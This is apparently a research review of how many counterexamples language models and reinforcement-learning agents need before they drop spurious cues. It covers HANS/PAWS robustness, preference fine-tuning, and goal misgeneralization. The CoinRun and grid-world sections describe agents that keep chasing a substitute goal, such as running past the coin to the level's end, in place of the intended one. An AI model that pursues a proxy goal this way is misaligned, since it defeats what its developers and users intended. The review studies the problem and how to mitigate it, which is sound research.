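### How much evidence a language model needs

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why fine-tuned language models rely on crude cues when better features can be decoded from the same models. BERT, for example, can treat "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the sentences contain the same words, even though a classifier can decode who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

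Their hypothesis was that the evidence a model needs depends on how *extractable* the core feature is compared with the spurious one. They measured extractability by *minimum description length*:

1. Label a set of examples by whether the feature is present, and divide the set into blocks of increasing size.
2. Train the model on the first block and let it predict the labels of the next. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer.
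3. Add that block to the training data, retrain, and predict the next one.
4. Sum the bits. A model learns an easy feature from the first few blocks, so later labels cost almost nothing.

The relative extractability of the core feature is the spurious feature's cost divided by the core feature's cost. This procedure can change all the model's weights, so unlike decoded accuracy, it measures how quickly the network learns a feature.

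To vary m, Lovering and colleagues started with equal numbers of examples that had both features and examples that had neither. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of these with examples that had only the spurious feature. No example had only the core feature, so examples without the spurious feature had a negative label at every value of m.

The first experiments trained a small recurrent network from random weights on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to extract, the network made no errors at m = 0.1%. This is 200 examples, though Lovering and colleagues call it a handful. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept failing even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. Extracting this core feature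 took about 1,000 times as many bits as extracting the spurious one. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the network overfitted the small early blocks and did worse than guessing, which inflated the number of bits.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The training sets had about 2,000 sentences, so m = 1% meant about 20 exceptions. For each pair, they recorded the lowest m at which the F-score exceeded 0.99.

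BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 all reached that score on all 20 pairs at some tested value of m. When the core feature was more extractable than the spurious one, they could do so at m = 0, where nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured the core feature. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the m required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For BERT, the difficulty of extracting the spurious feature alone predicted the required m better (a correlation of −0.71) than the difficulty of extracting the core feature alone did (0.44).

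These results don't show that a threshold exists, because a cut-off at 0.99 gives every pair a single crossing point whether its errors disappear suddenly or gradually. Lovering and colleagues also measured extractability before fine-tuning and use after it, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning damaged the representation of an unused core feature.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also distinguish between having a feature and preferring it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on data that supported a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, after checking that the model could learn each feature. They concluded that pretraining can teach a preference for linguistic rules, but only with abundant data.

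### A few hundred counterexamples in a large dataset

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studies exceptions to spurious correlations that already occur in two standard datasets. In MultiNLI, a sentence whose words all appear in another sentence usually follows from it. In QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, two questions with the same words are usually paraphrases. The HANS test set breaks the MultiNLI pattern, and a model that relied on word overlap would score 50% on it. The PAWS test set breaks the QQP pattern with pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning.

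| Model | HANS, after training on MultiNLI | PAWS, after training on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base, pretrained | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large, pretrained | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base, pretrained | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large, pretrained | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helps on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models generalise better from the few exceptions in the training data, rather than extrapolating to new patterns. They found 727 pairs among MultiNLI's 393,000 in which the words overlap completely but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. QQP has 247 comparable exceptions among 364,000 pairs.

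To test this explanation, they removed non-entailed pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, while removing equally many random pairs had no such effect. Most pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% of the data, about 25,000 pairs, had been removed. Only 727 of those pairs had complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap probably also serve as weaker counterexamples.

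The two datasets differ in difficulty as well as in the number of exceptions. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 HANS pairs, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. With as many PAWS pairs, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so a model needs more exceptions to learn the pattern.

A further experiment tested how a small number of exceptions affects accuracy. Training BERT on QQP together with other sentence-pair datasets raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions, 0.06% of QQP, lowered this to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

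Training time matters too. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, and the training loss on high-overlap exceptions took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. The slow-down theory predicts this delay. A shorter fine-tuning run would therefore make the same exceptions look insufficient.

All these scores come from the models' own answers, so BERT's low score on PAWS could mean either that it didn't represent word order or that it didn't use it. Kirichenko and colleagues' refits of BERT without minority groups on MultiNLI and CivilComments suggest that much of a core feature can survive, but the spurious features in those datasets were different.

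### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers now fine-tune language models on preferences and rewards as well as on labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It reports the same bias there.

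*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, at spurious ratios of 10% and 90%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse responses, and KTO trains it on responses marked individually as good or bad.

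In one instruction-following task, raising the ratio from 10% to 90% lowered the average accuracy of the DPO models from 40.1% to 37.1%. At 90%, KTO reached 39.9% and supervised fine-tuning 32.9%, so the choice of method mattered more than the ratio did for DPO. In another task, DPO's average rose slightly, from 11.9% to 13.3%, but the models differed widely. At 10%, the smallest model scored 34.0% and the other two scored 1.3% or less. Two ratios are too few to locate a threshold, and these scores again measure use.

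### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go right. The coin is the core feature, and the end of the level is the spurious one.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its goal doesn't.

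An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it often. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected randomly placed coins in 59.1% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves did so in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, even when no coins were randomly placed in training.

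They then placed the coin at random in a small share of training levels. In an earlier version, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they tested shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, and the published chart extends to 20%. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin much less often, and higher shares reduced these failures further. A reader of the team's blog post, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, noted from its chart that 2% cut the failures to a third.

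The curve therefore falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The steep part lies between zero and 2%, where the sweep has no measurements, so the improvement could occur suddenly at a threshold of 0.1% or steadily over the whole range. The image experiments that jump from ρ = 99% to 100% have the same gap.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

The sweep measures only the agent's behavior, so when every training level has the coin at the end, the results don't show whether the agent represents the coin without using it or doesn't represent it at all.

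The agent's network has two outputs, a policy that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This shows that neither output uses the coin much, but the network's earlier layers could still encode it.

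jbkjr and Langosco looked inside a similar agent that other researchers had trained, which also ran past misplaced coins. On standard levels, one pattern of activity in the network seemed to detect coins. On levels with random coins, several patterns responded to images containing coins, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but that the results were inconclusive. An untrained network might also respond to a bright yellow disc, so this sensitivity would need a floor before it could count as learning.

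In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton gave two reasons why the coin might contribute less to the critic's estimate once it has moved. The lower layers may respond to it less (a degraded feature), or the upper layers may give that response less weight (an unused feature). Hilton expected a mixture of both, and pointed out that the new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which could have changed the network's responses too.

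### Rarer exceptions in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares. Their agents moved through simple mazes in which the true goal and a substitute goal usually coincided. The share of levels in which the two goals differed ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the researchers also tested 0% and 100%.

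| Environment | True goal | Substitute goal | Share needed to learn the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

These figures are for ordinary training on randomly generated levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a threshold below which performance falls, but performance that rose in proportion to the share would also look like a threshold on their logarithmic axis. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with a larger share also reached the cheese in more of its possible positions, which suggests that part of the change is gradual.

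They also prove that an agent can fail to learn the intended goal if separating levels are rare enough. Each level's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of separating levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this agent when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. It also gives no numerical threshold for α in a real agent, because ε depends on how thoroughly training optimises.

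The training method can shift the share of exceptions at which the change happens by several orders of magnitude. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store levels with high *regret*, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and train on them more often. The strongest version also edits the stored levels and calculates the best return exactly. It learned the true goal in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate the best return instead, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. At a share of zero, the methods had no exceptions to train on, unless the edits could create some.

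Exceptions also differ in how strongly they contradict the substitute goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Even a small region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in many mazes, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A narrower spread was enough in CoinRun, where Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

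### Why these shares are not on one scale

| Setting | Share of exceptions | Number of exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, easy core feature | 0.1% | 200 | No errors |
| MultiNLI, pretrained models | 0.2% | 727 | 62–77% on HANS |
| QQP, pretrained models | 0.07% | 247 | 36–43% on PAWS |
| CoinRun | 2% | About 2,000 levels | Failures cut to about a third |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | New levels throughout training | Learns the true goal |
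| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | New levels throughout training | Learns the true goal |

The shares of exceptions in MultiNLI and CoinRun aren't directly comparable. MultiNLI's 727 exceptions are 0.2% of all its pairs, but most pairs don't have complete word overlap. Lovering and colleagues cite a separate count in which about 10% of the pairs with lexical overlap contradict the cue. In CoinRun, every level has a right-hand end, so the spurious feature is always present and 2% of all levels is also 2% of the levels with that feature.

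Some nominal exceptions are also uninformative. If the 55.5% baseline applies to the CoinRun sweep, an agent that just runs right still collects more than half of the randomly placed coins, so only about 0.9% of levels would penalise it, rather than 2%.

The feedback also differs. A classifier receives the correct label for every exception, but an agent has to reach the coin before it gets any reward. However, because collecting the coin ends the episode, levels in which the agent runs past it can last longer and so supply more than their share of the training steps.

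Finally, the studies use different standards of success. Lovering and colleagues require an F-score above 0.99. None of the MultiNLI models, and not even the CoinRun agent trained at 2%, would count as having switched to the core feature by a standard that strict.
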